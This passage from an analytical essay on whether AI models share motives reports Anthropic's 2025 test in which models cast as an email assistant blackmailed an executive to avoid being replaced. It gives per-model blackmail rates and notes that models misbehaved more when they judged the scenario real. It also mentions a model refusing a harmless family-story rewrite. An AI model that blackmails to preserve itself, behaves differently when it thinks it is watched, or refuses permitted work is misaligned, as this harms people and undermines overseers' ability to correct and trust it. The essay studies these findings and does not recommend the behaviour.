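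They differ more in what they say about motive. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec describe a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then those of the user. They tell the model not to pursue further goals of its own. Anthropic says it wants Claude to have good values that it holds as its own and to use judgement in applying them, although Anthropic gives priority to safety while humans are still learning how far they can trust AI. If both companies got exactly what they asked for, neither model would blackmail anybody, but the two would have different final goals. OpenAI's model would refrain because nobody with authority had given it the goal of blackmailing someone, and Anthropic's partly because it cared about the victim.

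Models that share a specification may not even behave alike. In the study, OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly on about 26,000 requests. In a sample of requests where they disagreed most, all five answers broke OpenAI's specification 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the specification's principles conflict. For example, models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information, and these principles conflict when a request about a risky chemical might come from a legitimate researcher.

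The judges also had trouble with the text. Three models from different companies assessed whether the answers complied, and any two agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. One judge approved because the refusal served the user's real interests, and another objected because the family was entitled to adapt its own story. A written constitution can therefore influence every model a company makes without making them all behave alike, since it can be interpreted in different ways.

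### What models do under pressure

In 2025 Anthropic tested the actions, rather than the opinions, of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company and was told to promote American interests. Emails then showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace the assistant with a system that had opposite goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail him, but the researchers arranged the story so that nothing else seemed likely to work.

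In 100 trials of each model, the rates of blackmail were as follows for ten of the 16.

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 51% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% |
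| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0% |

Five companies each had at least one model that blackmailed Kyle in 79% or more of its trials, which is unlikely to be chance. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers took this consistency as evidence of a deeper problem with such systems, rather than of one developer's habits. That conclusion looks too simple given the rest of the table. Anthropic's own models range from 10% to 96%, so we can't predict a model's rate well from its developer, and whatever the models have in common did not make them all similarly likely to blackmail.

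How much this matters depends on whether we worry about all of the models or any of them. If the first five models in the table each faced the situation once and acted independently, at least one would almost certainly blackmail Kyle, since the chance that none would is about one in 74,000. The chance that all five would is only about 47%.

The test supports a shared instrumental goal much better than a shared final one. The researchers supplied the final goal, and being replaced would have stopped the model from pursuing it, so a model that reasoned competently about means had a reason to resist. Some models still misbehaved when the researchers gave them no goal and only threatened to replace them. This result is more suggestive of a motive the models already had. That motive could be a wish to continue, or it could come from the many stories in their training data in which a threatened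 machine fights back. No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals.

Small changes to the situation changed the rates greatly. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from about zero to 12% after a short addition to the prompt. In another experiment, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. Two models with the same motive could therefore have very different rates because one was better at noticing that Kyle's company did not exist. At the time, Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use, and developers have since replaced most of the models it tested.

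### How far like answers support like motives

These findings make it unreasonable to treat language models as independent. If one capable model gets a question wrong or resorts to blackmail under pressure, we should consider it more likely that another would do the same, even if a different company made it. This is the case in the earlier calculations where members share an unknown *p*, which makes unanimity much more likely than if we simply multiplied their individual probabilities. But sharing *p* does not make it close to 1, and nearly every study that reports a rate for individual models or answers found plenty of exceptions.

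Inferring shared motives from similar answers is a further step, and some evidence supports it better than others. The river metaphor is weak evidence, just as two actors speaking the same line from a script doesn't show that they want the same things. Shared mistakes are evidence of shared beliefs, which can produce uniform conduct without a shared motive. If every model underestimated the danger of the same chemical, they might all give the same harmful advice while trying to help. Measured preferences are better evidence, but they mostly show what models choose when the choice has no consequences.

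With present models, it is also unclear whether to count each model as one mind or each running copy as a separate mind. Anthropic's researchers used a sentence of instructions to give their models the goal of serving American interests, and presumably could have given the same models the opposite goal in the same way. If a thousand copies of one model receive different instructions, they may act on a thousand different goals while sharing whatever tendencies training gave them. For a claim about motive, the copies seem the better unit, because each acts separately.

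Training can also change the shared tendencies. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on United States census data. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations that were not in the training examples. The same kind of technique would presumably also work for preferences that no citizens' assembly would approve. Common data and methods may therefore explain why most models resemble each other when their developers do not try to make them different. They are much weaker evidence that no artificial mind will ever want a particular thing, because a single developer could deliberately train an exception.
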